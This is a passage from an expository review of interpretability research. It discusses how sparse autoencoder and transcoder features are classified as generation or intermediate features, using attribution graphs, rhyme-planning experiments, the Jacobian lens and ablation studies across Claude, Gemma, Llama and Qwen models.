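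Zhuo and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to use this expectation only as a tiebreaker and to override it when the passages or tokens gave stronger evidence. That is a sensible way to get better labels, and they used the labels to study what each sub-network specialises in, a question that doesn't depend on the depth pattern. But if someone labelled several layers this way and found more "Say" labels in the deep ones, the count would not be independent evidence for the pattern, because the tiebreaker favours "Say" for deep features and other labels for shallow ones.

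## Defining a feature's role by its place in the model's computation

The two scores of Arad and colleagues both tend to be low for features in the middle layers, so they provide little information about those features. A fourth definition covers them as well because it is based on a feature's connections, which are the earlier features that activate it and the later features or tokens it promotes. Under this definition, a generation feature is one whose main connections lead to output tokens. A feature that mostly activates other features has an intermediate role, even if it has a large effect on the text.

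The argument for looking at connections is that features can have the same effect for different reasons. A feature for Texas and a feature for saying "Austin" may both make "Austin" more likely after a question about the capital of Texas, so an experiment on that question alone might not distinguish them. But if the question were about the largest city in Texas, the first feature should help the model write "Houston", while the second would still promote "Austin". Someone who knows what each feature feeds into can predict this difference.

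### Attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues map these connections with attribution graphs. The nodes of a graph are the features active on one prompt, together with the input tokens and the likely output tokens. Each edge gives the effect of one node on another.

A graph of this kind needs features that describe what the model's layers compute. Sparse autoencoders are not ideal for this because they reconstruct their own input. The graphs therefore use transcoders, which have the same kind of encoder and decoder but read an MLP's input and predict its output. A transcoder feature's decoder vector estimates part of what the MLP adds to the residual stream when the feature is active, whereas a sparse autoencoder feature's decoder vector represents a component already in the stream. In a cross-layer transcoder, the kind that Lindsey and colleagues use, a feature reads from the stream at one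 layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

Lindsey and colleagues' transcoder has 30 million features across all layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It replaces the MLPs in what *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, calls a replacement model. They run the original model on the same prompt and copy its attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from earlier ones. They also add error nodes, which have no interpretation, to make up the difference between the transcoder's predictions and the real MLP outputs.

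With the attention patterns and the scaling of the normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. In the simplest case, where feature $s$ affects a later feature $t$ at the same position and attention plays no part, the contribution is

$$w_{s \to t} = a_s\,(v_s \cdot k_t).$$

Here $a_s$ and $v_s$ are the activation and decoder vector of the earlier feature, and $k_t$ is the encoder vector of the later one. If the Texas feature has activation 4 and the dot product of $v_s$ and $k_t$ is 0.5, it adds 2 to the input of the "say Austin" feature. Replacing $k_t$ with a token's column of the unembedding turns the dot product into the logit weight. Vocabulary projection therefore gives only the edges that end at the output, while an attribution graph also includes the edges between features.

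The full graphs are too large to read, so Lindsey and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output, then group features with related meanings by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that reduces this manual work.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, which promote the answer.

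The Texas and "say a capital" features make "Austin" more likely both directly and through the "say Austin" features, and even the Dallas features have direct positive connections to "Austin". The model therefore seems to combine two-step reasoning with a simple association between Dallas and Austin.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Claude itself. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features and had little effect on the Texas features. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model's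 completions were no longer capitals.

They then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Features for other places also redirected the answer, but some places that were not U.S. states needed stronger injections.

The changes in the model's answers are better evidence than the changes in other features. The intervention holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect on features before that layer automatically agrees with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the effects on the output as the most important check. They also chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not have fitted the labels to the results.

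The swap is the clearest evidence that the Texas features have an intermediate role. The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and the replacement features made the model write the capital of California, not "California" itself. In most of the paper's graphs, input features lead to more abstract features, which lead to output features. Arad and colleagues found broadly the same order across the layers of Gemma 2.

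Some features near the output have a negative edge to a token, so a late position alone doesn't make something a generation feature. Lindsey and colleagues often found late features that are active just before a particular token and make that token less likely. One lowers the probability of "Austin" where it is the likely next word. A similar one lowers the probability of "rabbit" but raises that of the fragments "ra" and "bit". The researchers suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure of their exact role or why they are so common.

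### How a feature's role changes with the prompt

The same feature can have different roles in different graphs. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly answers 27. The features for "4 + 5" push the model towards saying "9" by default. But when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the same features also activate later ones that use 9 as an intermediate result. If we classified the "4 + 5" features on the prompt "4 + 5 =", we would probably call them generation features for "9", which would be wrong for the longer prompt.

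Another arithmetic feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token was the year of publication, 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36. Suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but the indirect effect, through features for the sum and the output, was strong enough to change the prediction. The feature's logit weights alone would therefore have given a poor idea of its importance. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998.

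An attribution graph covers one prompt, so it can establish only what a feature does on that prompt. It can suggest that a feature is a "say Austin" feature. To apply that label in general, a researcher would have to test the feature as the causal definitions do and find that it promotes "Austin" across many prompts.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In the Dallas example, the "say Austin" features affect the very next token. Lindsey and colleagues also found features that affect a token several words later. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They had expected the model to choose "rabbit" only at the end of the line, by combining features for the rhyme with features for the meaning.

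Important parts of the graph were at the newline before the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" there, before the model had written any of the line. These planned-word features connected to "say rabbit" features at the last position before the rhyme, and the "say rabbit" features promoted the word "rabbit".

To check whether the newline mattered, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature at one position at a time. This affected the last word only when they did it at the newline. The "green" feature, which they had found in another poem, is active on the word "green" and its misspellings in many kinds of text, so that text alone would suggest an ordinary input feature.

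The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. They also had the model rewrite the whole line under each intervention, with 500 samples per experiment, and it restructured the line to end on a different word.

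In a wider test, Lindsey and colleagues injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight," for example, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green", which doesn't rhyme. One line they count as a success ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", so the feature may promote the idea of the animal as well as the word.

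The 70 percent result shows that planned-word features can control the end of a line when a researcher injects them, but not how often the model uses such features on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the transcoder missed the features in the other half or whether the model doesn't always plan.

### How often the graphs give useful insight

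Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They took their published examples from that quarter, and describe them as existence proofs and a biased sample. They write that even in these cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does. We therefore can't use the graphs to estimate what share of features has each role.

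The graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they omit features that work by changing where the model attends. The replacement model may also compute the right answer differently from Claude, so an indirect effect that appears in a graph may not exist in Claude. The simplified diagrams also depend on the researchers' judgement about which features belong together.

### Planning in smaller models

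Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiments on Claude, but several have looked for planning in models with public weights. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. A representation of a token must cause the model to write that token later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the token (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". This would be backward planning only if that representation helped to produce the word "is", which is predictable without knowing the capital.

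One study tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" more than 80 percent of the time.

In the larger model's graphs, features for "accountant" activated "say a/an" features, which promoted "an". Ablating the features for the planned word made the model worse at examples that required "an". In examples where a model had failed, multiplying the activations of these features by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect where the right answer was "a", the more common word.

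The "accountant" features promote "an" largely through other features, so their own logit weights would not fully explain the effect. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the "accountant" features while holding all other features fixed, so that only the direct effect remained. Ablation then did less harm, and amplification hurt as often as it helped.

Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line to steer the models towards a new rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models used the new rhyme in up to about 40 percent of cases, a fairly large effect given that the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60 percent of the time without steering. But the rest of the new line didn't prepare for the new rhyme. When they removed the last word and had the steered model supply it again, the model was just as likely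 to find the new rhyme after its original line as after the line it had written under steering. They conclude that these models plan forward but show no strong backward planning in couplets.

In a small minority of couplets, the largest models had features that promoted one word a few tokens early, such as a "say night" feature that was active before "in the night". Steering with such features in children's stories sometimes made the models write a whole suitable phrase, depending on the steering strength.

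Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to repeat the Claude steering experiment on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He found rhyme features by searching for decoder vectors that point to words with a given ending. As with Claude, steering worked at only one position, but that position came too late to suggest planning. It was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme, in six of seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, and the token before that in the seventh. Steering at the newline had no effect on the rhyme.

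When Jacopin steered at the newline and had the models write the whole line, the injected word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them. The rhyme at the end stayed the same. A feature for "green" in Claude made a line end in "green", whereas the features Jacopin found made the models output their words immediately.

Jacopin's search was likely to produce this result because it selected features whose decoder vectors point at words, and would have missed a plan stored in some other form. He therefore ran a test without a transcoder. At every layer, he replaced the entire stream vector at the newline with one from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline, so these small models are unlikely to keep much of a plan at the newline. Jacopin treats his result as a limit on how far the Claude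 finding extends, not as a refutation of it.

Model size may explain much of the disagreement. Using 1,000 synthetic couplets, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme from the stream vector at different positions, and compared accuracy at the newline with accuracy at the first token of the new line. In Gemma-3 models, the newline's largest advantage in any layer grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, the newline had a clear advantage only in the largest model. But as Hanna and Ameisen point out, a probe can find information that the model never uses, so these results don't establish that the rhyme information at the newline has any effect.

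*What's the plan?* (2026) describes a similar example from a sparse autoencoder, a feature at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B that is active on words rhyming with "night". In couplets with that rhyme, it is usually active on the last word of the first line and on the newline that follows, but not on the newline after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. Steering with it produces the rhyme. A feature in Llama 3.1 8B also responds to the rhyming words, but not specifically to the newline after them, and steering the rhyme at the newline doesn't work in that model. The paper calls these observations suggestive.

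### Whether a feature for a later token counts

The definition of a generation feature doesn't require the tokens it promotes to come next. When the "rabbit" feature is active at the newline, it makes "rabbit" more likely six words later, so it seems reasonable to count it as a generation feature.

Almost any feature affects some later token, so counting every such effect would make nearly every feature the model uses a generation feature. The Texas features, for example, would be generation features for "Austin". Hanna and Ameisen's first condition offers a way to narrow the category by requiring a feature to represent the same token that it causes. The "rabbit" feature meets this condition, but the Texas features don't, because they represent "Texas" and cause "Austin".

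The role of the "green" feature depends on where it is active. On the word "green" in ordinary text, it represents the word already there, but at the newline of a couplet, it helps to produce a word that comes later. Hanna and Ameisen likewise report that their "accountant" features seem simply to represent the word, whether or not the model is planning to write it. It would be more accurate to say that such a feature acts as a generation feature at certain positions than to assign it one permanent role.

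The timing of a feature's effect also affects which tests can detect it. Arad and colleagues' output score measures only the effect on the next token, so it could be near zero for a feature that controls the end of a line. Paulo and colleagues had the model write up to eight tokens, which might be just enough to reach the rhyme. A test that amplifies the feature at every position, as many steering experiments do, would probably find an effect but couldn't show when the feature normally acts.

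### Why training produces features that the next token doesn't need

Language models learn by predicting the next token, so it may seem odd that they have features for anything else. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how this happens. They call a feature useless for the next token if a perfect predictor of that token could do without it. Training adjusts the model's weights along a gradient, the direction of change that most reduces the prediction error. For any position and layer, they split this gradient into three parts:

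$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}.$$

The direct part comes from the next token. The pre-cached part comes from later tokens, because later positions can attend to the current one and use the information stored there. This could explain a feature for a planned rhyme. The shared part arises because the model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position may also be active at others where it doesn't help with anything later in the text.

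Rofin and colleagues tested this on a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represented even the squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, though less well than the others. The direct part of the gradient had no detectable effect on these representations, whereas the other two parts helped to form them. They also trained small models on children's stories with the pre-cached part blocked. This raised the prediction error from 2.53 to 3.29, but the models still learned simple syntax.

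Retraining a large model in this way costs too much, so for Gemma 2 2B they compared the effects of ablating features in the finished model. If $d_j$ is the KL divergence that ablating a feature at position $i$ causes in the prediction of token $j$, then

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}.$$

Suppose ablating a feature changes the prediction of the next token by 0.1 and the predictions of the nine tokens after it by 0.02 each. The later changes add up to 0.18, so $Q$ is 1.8. Most of the feature's effect is on later tokens, although its largest effect on any single token is on the next one.

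Rofin and colleagues calculated $Q$ for 14,565 sparse autoencoder features from layer 15. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more likely than others to have very high or very low values. Steering with high-$Q$ features also produced more code and punctuation than average. But $Q$ measures only how much the predictions change and when, so even when it is high, the later tokens may have nothing in common that a person could describe.

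Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the residual stream, and checked which feature directions the maps relied on. Features with high $Q$ contributed less to these predictions than features that mainly affect the next token. The researchers conclude that a later token can often be predicted because neighbouring predictions need similar features. Such predictability alone therefore doesn't show that the model planned the token. They didn't study couplets, so this doesn't rule out planning there, but it is a further reason to require an intervention as evidence of planning.

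### Directions that dispose a model to say a word

An attribution graph traces connections on a single prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) instead averages over many prompts, to find directions that tend to make a model say a particular word either now or later. For each layer $\ell$, the paper calculates

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

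where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream vector at position $t$ and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's vector at the same or a later position $t'$. The average covers 1,000 prompts and all such pairs of positions. The result is a matrix that estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ usually affects the end of the computation. The paper calls the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a matrix of derivatives.

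The Jacobian lens maps a feature direction $v_i$ to $U^{\top} J_\ell\, v_i$, while vocabulary projection maps it to $U^{\top} v_i$. The two are identical if $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which is roughly true in the last layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens also includes the average indirect effect. The lens also gives each token the direction to which its score responds at each layer. These directions are not sparse autoencoder features, although the paper suggests they could be a subset of the model's features.

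Some experiments show that a direction of this kind doesn't make the model say the corresponding word immediately. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a message saying that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, while the direction for "lightning" was injected. The model didn't write "lightning" until the point in its answer where it named the thought.

The lens also showed a planned rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night," it showed "fight" at the start of the next line, before the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The researchers then swapped the stream's components along the "fight" and "light" directions. The model now wrote "morning" in place of "coming" and ended the line with "light". So the direction affected the next word as well as the rhyme, as the "rabbit" features had in the older Claude model.

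These directions can also serve as intermediate steps. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider". When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 prompts of this kind, replacing the unspoken intermediate word produced the answer that matched the new word in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

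This makes it harder to separate generation features from intermediate ones. The researchers selected the "spider" direction because it makes the model more likely to say "spider", but in this prompt it helps produce a number. Perhaps the Texas features in the Dallas example would similarly make the model say "Texas" if the prompt asked for the state. In the last few layers, the lens shows the token the model is about to write instead of these unspoken words. Directions in these layers are closer to the "say Austin" features.

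A direction can push a model to say a word without pushing it to write the kind of text the word names. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when they asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Tests on eight passages showed the same pattern. The "Spanish" direction promotes the name of the language, and other parts of the residual stream evidently keep the model writing in Spanish.

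The lens covers only part of what a model represents. It has directions only for single tokens, so in its basic form it misses concepts that take several tokens to name. Its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. When the researchers approximated stream vectors with small sets of these directions, usually no more than 25, the sets never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the vectors.

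## Does the token list read from the weights predict the real effect?

Unlike vocabulary projection, the Jacobian lens estimates what later layers do with a feature. Researchers still widely use vocabulary projection because it takes only one matrix product per feature. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, vocabulary projection assumes that the unembedding can decode the residual stream at any layer, although the model applies the unembedding only after the last layer. If this assumption is correct, a feature whose list begins with "freezer" makes the model more likely to write "freezer". Otherwise, the listed tokens may have little to do with what the model writes.

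### How the list can be wrong

Suppose a feature at layer 10 adds 5 to the logit of "freezer" through the unembedding alone. If no later layer responds to the feature, its total effect on that logit is also 5. But a later MLP might respond by raising the logit of "ice" by 8, and the feature would then mainly promote "ice" even though "freezer" comes first in its token list. The "primary" feature, which made the model write "school", seems to work like this. A later layer could also lower the logit of "freezer" by 5, which would cancel the feature's direct effect on it.

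In models with tied embeddings, the residual stream right after the word "freezer" still carries the word's embedding, which gives "freezer" a high logit. Text rarely repeats a word immediately, so later layers probably have to counteract this.

The list can also miss tokens that the feature promotes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* objects that the logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. If the model represents "freezer" along one direction at layer 10 and along another at the final layer, a layer 10 feature could reliably promote the word even though its list is unreadable.

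The final normalisation causes errors even in the last layer, where nothing can rewrite a feature, because it depends on the whole stream vector. Let $r$ be the root mean square of the stream with the feature and $r'$ its value without the feature. If $y_t$ is the logit of token $t$ and $w_t$ is the feature's logit weight on it, including the learned multipliers, then removing a feature with activation $a_i$ changes the logit by

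$$\Delta y_t = -\frac{a_i w_t}{r'} + \left(\frac{r}{r'} - 1\right) y_t.$$

Vocabulary projection gives only $w_t$. The second part rescales every logit, whether or not the feature has anything to do with the token. Suppose $r$ is 1, $r'$ is 0.9, "freezer" has a logit of 15, and $a_i w_t$ is 1.35. Removing the feature subtracts 1.5 from the logit of "freezer", but the rescaling adds about 1.67, so the logit rises by about 0.17 even though the feature promoted the token. A competing token with a logit of 14 and no contribution from the feature rises by about 1.56, so "freezer" still becomes less likely relative to its competitor. The list was right that the feature promotes "freezer", but someone who looked only at that token's logit would think it was wrong.

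Liu and Deng normalised each feature direction separately and checked whether this distorted the ranking of features. Across 128 attention heads in Gemma-2-9B, scores with and without the normalisation had average rank correlations of about 0.88 to 0.98, depending on the layer. This suggests that the learned multipliers don't change the ranking much. But both versions leave out the rest of the stream, and the scores were for attention rather than output tokens, so the check doesn't measure the error in the example above.

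Several methods try to correct for later layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the tuned lens, which trains one map per layer to match the model's final output, and reports the criticism that this captures correlations instead of causes. On prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer. For a Texas feature, it might list "Austin" only because the two often occur together. The Jacobian lens averages measured effects across contexts. If a feature raises a token's logit by 5 in one context out of ten and does nothing in the others, the average is 0.5, which is wrong in all ten. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that sensitivity is uneven across positions and the lens works significantly better when it uses only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the strongest effects.

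### One list for reading and one for writing

Liu and Deng argue that a feature needs two token lists because its encoder and decoder do different things. For the writing side, they use the normalised vocabulary projection of the decoder vector. For the reading side, they compute

$$\ell_i^{\text{in}} = E\,k_i,$$

where $k_i$ is the encoder vector and $E$ is the matrix of input embeddings, with one row per token. A token scores high if its embedding points along the direction that the encoder detects, so the token should tend to activate the feature.

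They then needed a rule for deciding whether a list is coherent. From 23 candidate measures they chose three that overlap only moderately:

- Spelling: the average similarity in spelling among the top ten tokens. For two strings $s$ and $t$ it is $1 - d(s,t)/\max(|s|,|t|)$, where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other. "Freezer" and "freezer" score 0.86, while "red" and "blue" score 0.
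- Meaning: the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the top ten tokens, which is high if the model represents them as related.
- Concentration: the entropy of the top hundred scores after a softmax. It is close to 0 if one token dominates and reaches its maximum, $\ln 100$ or about 4.605, if all hundred are equal.

A list counts as coherent only if it passes all three tests. The "freezer" feature passes easily, with an entropy of 0.08, which means nearly all the probability is on one token. The rule favours features that promote one word in several spellings. It would probably reject a feature that promotes colour names, because their spellings differ so much, and one that promotes hundreds of "-ing" verbs about equally.

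For the writing side, Liu and Deng set the cut-off for each of the three measures at its median among the features of a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and used the same cut-offs at every other layer. Half of the features at that layer therefore pass each criterion, whatever the quality of their token lists. An average of 24 to 26 percent of features per layer passed all three criteria in the two Gemma-2 models, and 21 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Moving the cut-offs to the 25th percentile raised the figure for Gemma-2-9B from 26 to 50 percent, and moving them to the 75th percentile lowered it to 10 percent. The overall shares are therefore weak evidence of how many generation features a model has.

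The change from layer to layer is more informative. On the writing side, the ranking of layers by pass rate stayed almost the same under all these cut-offs, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. The reading side was less stable, with correlations down to 0.72. One reason may be that its entropy cut-offs for the Gemma models, 4.6048 and 4.6050, are just below the maximum of 4.6052, so the third criterion separates nearly flat lists from slightly flatter ones.

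To check the rule, Liu and Deng had Llama-3-70B-Instruct classify thousands of features by whether each feature's top five tokens shared one meaning. Its classifications matched the rule's about nine times in ten. However, they included only features that had passed all three criteria or failed all three, which left out the borderline cases, where disagreement is most likely.

### Tied embeddings and the U-shape

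In both Gemma-2 models, the share of features with coherent writing-side lists is high in the first layers, falls through the middle and rises again towards the end. Taken at face value, this U-shape would mean that many of the earliest features push the model towards particular next tokens.

Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate matrices for reading and scoring tokens, gives a different result. Its writing-side lists are almost never coherent in the first layers, but the coherent share then climbs steadily to over 50 percent at the last layer. Its reading-side lists are very often coherent in the first layers and hardly ever after the first third of the model. The two shares cross at around layer 11, where both are below 1 percent.

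| Model | Embeddings | Coherent writing-side lists | Coherent reading-side lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | Tied | Many early, few in the middle, many late | Many early, few in the middle, many late |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Separate | Almost none early, over half at the end | Many early, almost none after the first third |

Tied embeddings explain the difference between Gemma and Llama well. In early layers the residual stream is still largely the current token's embedding, so a feature that detects "freezer" has a direction close to that embedding. Gemma uses the same embedding to score "freezer" as an output, which puts the word at the top of the feature's writing-side list. Llama scores it with a separate unembedding column that need not resemble the feature's direction, so the list is usually a jumble. The features in the left arm of Gemma's U-shape are therefore probably mostly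 detectors.

The Gemma autoencoders also make a feature's input and output sides harder to tell apart. The cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors averages about 0.8 in Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. It is substantially lower throughout Llama-3.1-8B. This comparison can't isolate the effect of tying the embedding and unembedding matrices, because the models differ in many other ways, including who trained the autoencoders and how. A cleaner test would be to train the same model twice, once with tied matrices and once with separate ones.

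A coherent token list is weak evidence of a generation feature in an early layer of a tied model. It is much better evidence in a late layer, because late-layer lists are coherent in both tied and untied models.

### Removing features with coherent lists

A coherent list might not predict a feature's effect, so Liu and Deng also ablated features. They sampled eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B, and drew 100 features with coherent lists from each. For each feature, they took the passage that activated it most, cut it off at the token where the activation peaked, and ran the model on it. They then measured how much ablating the feature changed the logit of the top token on its list.

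For comparison, they ablated a control feature that came from the same layer, failed all three criteria, was active at the same position, and had a decoder vector of nearly the same length. They found a suitable control for 51 to 99 of the 100 features in each layer. Ablating the feature with the coherent list changed the logit more than ablating its control in 88 to 100 percent of the pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for these features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. The table gives five of the sixteen layers.

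| Model and layer | Median logit change, coherent list | Median logit change, control | Median KL divergence, coherent list | Median KL divergence, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.0001 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.023 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 0.378 | 0.0005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 0.068 | 0.0035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 0.123 | 0.0017 |

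These effects are large, since a logit change of 7.1 multiplies or divides a token's odds by more than a thousand if the other logits stay the same. So a feature usually does influence the logit of the top token in a coherent list, at least when the feature is at its maximum activation.

The comparison with the controls is less impressive than it looks. Liu and Deng measured both changes on the token at the top of the first feature's list, and there was no particular reason to expect the control to affect that token. They also matched the lengths of the decoder vectors but not the activations. Ablation removes the activation times the vector, and the passage was the one on which the first feature was most active, while the control just happened to be active there. If the first feature was ten times as active, this alone would make its logit change about ten times as large and its KL divergence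 about a hundred times as large, because for small changes the divergence grows with the square of the change.

The experiment also ignores the sign of the change. A feature that lowered the logit of its top token would count as a success, even though the list predicts an increase. The experiment tests only one token per feature, so a list could pass with the right word at the top and nineteen irrelevant ones below it. That would matter for any method that uses the whole list. Checking for this would require comparing the predicted and actual changes across many tokens.

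The result for layer 5 of Gemma also shows why changing a token's logit isn't enough to make a feature a generation feature. If the feature detects "freezer", removing it may well lower the logit of "freezer" by 1.4. But the model would almost never write "freezer" twice in a row, so its output would hardly change. The median KL divergence at layer 5 is about a tenth of the median at layer 40.

### A test on ordinary text

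Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, filled several of these gaps. They studied features that correspond to one word and its variants, which they found by comparing each decoder vector with all the input embeddings and keeping the features that were much closer to one token than to any other. They then ablated each feature wherever it was active in 4,096 stretches of web text and averaged the signed change in that token's logit. They paired the features with controls whose average activation was between half and twice the feature's own.

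They repeated this for every layer in seven combinations of model and autoencoder. In 178 of 208 layers, removing the features lowered their tokens' logits significantly more than removing the controls did. This is stronger evidence that the lists tend to predict the direction of the effect correctly, because neither unusually strong activations nor changes in the wrong direction can explain this result.

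However, the effects were much smaller than those in Liu and Deng. The table shows the average logit change for the first and last quarters of the layers in two models, each with two families of autoencoders. Gemma Scope is Google's public collection, and BatchTopK is a variant of TopK.

| Model and autoencoders | First quarter of layers | Last quarter of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | −0.020 | −0.262 |
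| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | −0.010 | −0.043 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 |

A logit change of −0.262 lowers a token's odds by 23 percent, and one of −0.020 lowers them by 2 percent. Across the models, only 13 percent of features for ordinary nouns changed their token's logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58 percent of features for numbers. A feature can therefore have a coherent token list but little effect on the listed word in everyday text.

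The change with depth fits the idea that later layers take over the effects of early features. Cho and colleagues found that ablating early features disrupted the layers that followed 4 to 16 times as much in total as ablating late features did, but barely affected the early features' own tokens at the output. An early feature's token list therefore covers only a small part of what the feature does.

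In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a feature lowered its token's logit in 88 percent of 2,872 cases. This isn't strictly a test of vocabulary projection, because Cho and colleagues chose the token by its input embedding, which Llama doesn't use to score output. They also found that the Llama features were often redundant, evidently because other features carried much of the same information. When they removed a feature and projected the residual stream at the same layer onto the vocabulary, the token's rank number no more than doubled for 96 to 98 percent of features in two Llama-based models, compared with 62 to 71 percent in the Gemma-2 models. A token list describes what one feature adds, but it can't show whether the model would have reached the same result without that feature.

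### The same feature in different contexts

A feature's list is fixed, so using it to predict an effect assumes that the effect is similar wherever the feature is active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with three types of autoencoder. They removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in all the logits each time. They compared the reconstruction without the feature to the reconstruction with it, so that the autoencoder's reconstruction error would not affect the result.

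Removing a feature always subtracts a multiple of the same vector at layer 12. If the later layers simply passed this on, the logit changes would all point in roughly the same direction. Hoang and colleagues scaled each change to length 1, giving vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$, and measured their agreement by the average cosine similarity between pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j \neq k} u_j \cdot u_k.$$

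One group of features helps the model recall which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 such features with enough data, only 25 had effects that pointed consistently in one direction. More had effects that varied within a small number of directions, but most had no clear structure. Another group of 239 features was active throughout tasks such as copying a word, following a made-up rule or translating. Only 3 of them had a consistent direction. This makes sense for a feature that supports copying, since it should help the model write "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, and no fixed list could contain every word that someone might ask the model to copy.

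The test compares changes across the whole vocabulary, which is stricter than most uses of a token list require. Suppose a feature raises "freezer" by 1 in every context, but also shifts each of 250,000 other tokens up or down by 0.01, at random in each context. The random shifts add up to a vector of length 5, so the average cosine similarity between two contexts would be only about 0.04. The feature would fail the test even though its list correctly predicts the one token that matters. Hoang and colleagues' results show that a list is a poor summary of everything a feature does to the logits, but not how often its top tokens are wrong. Hoang and colleagues also selected the features by their role in particular tasks, and note that other layers and larger models might give different results.

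### Features that direct attention

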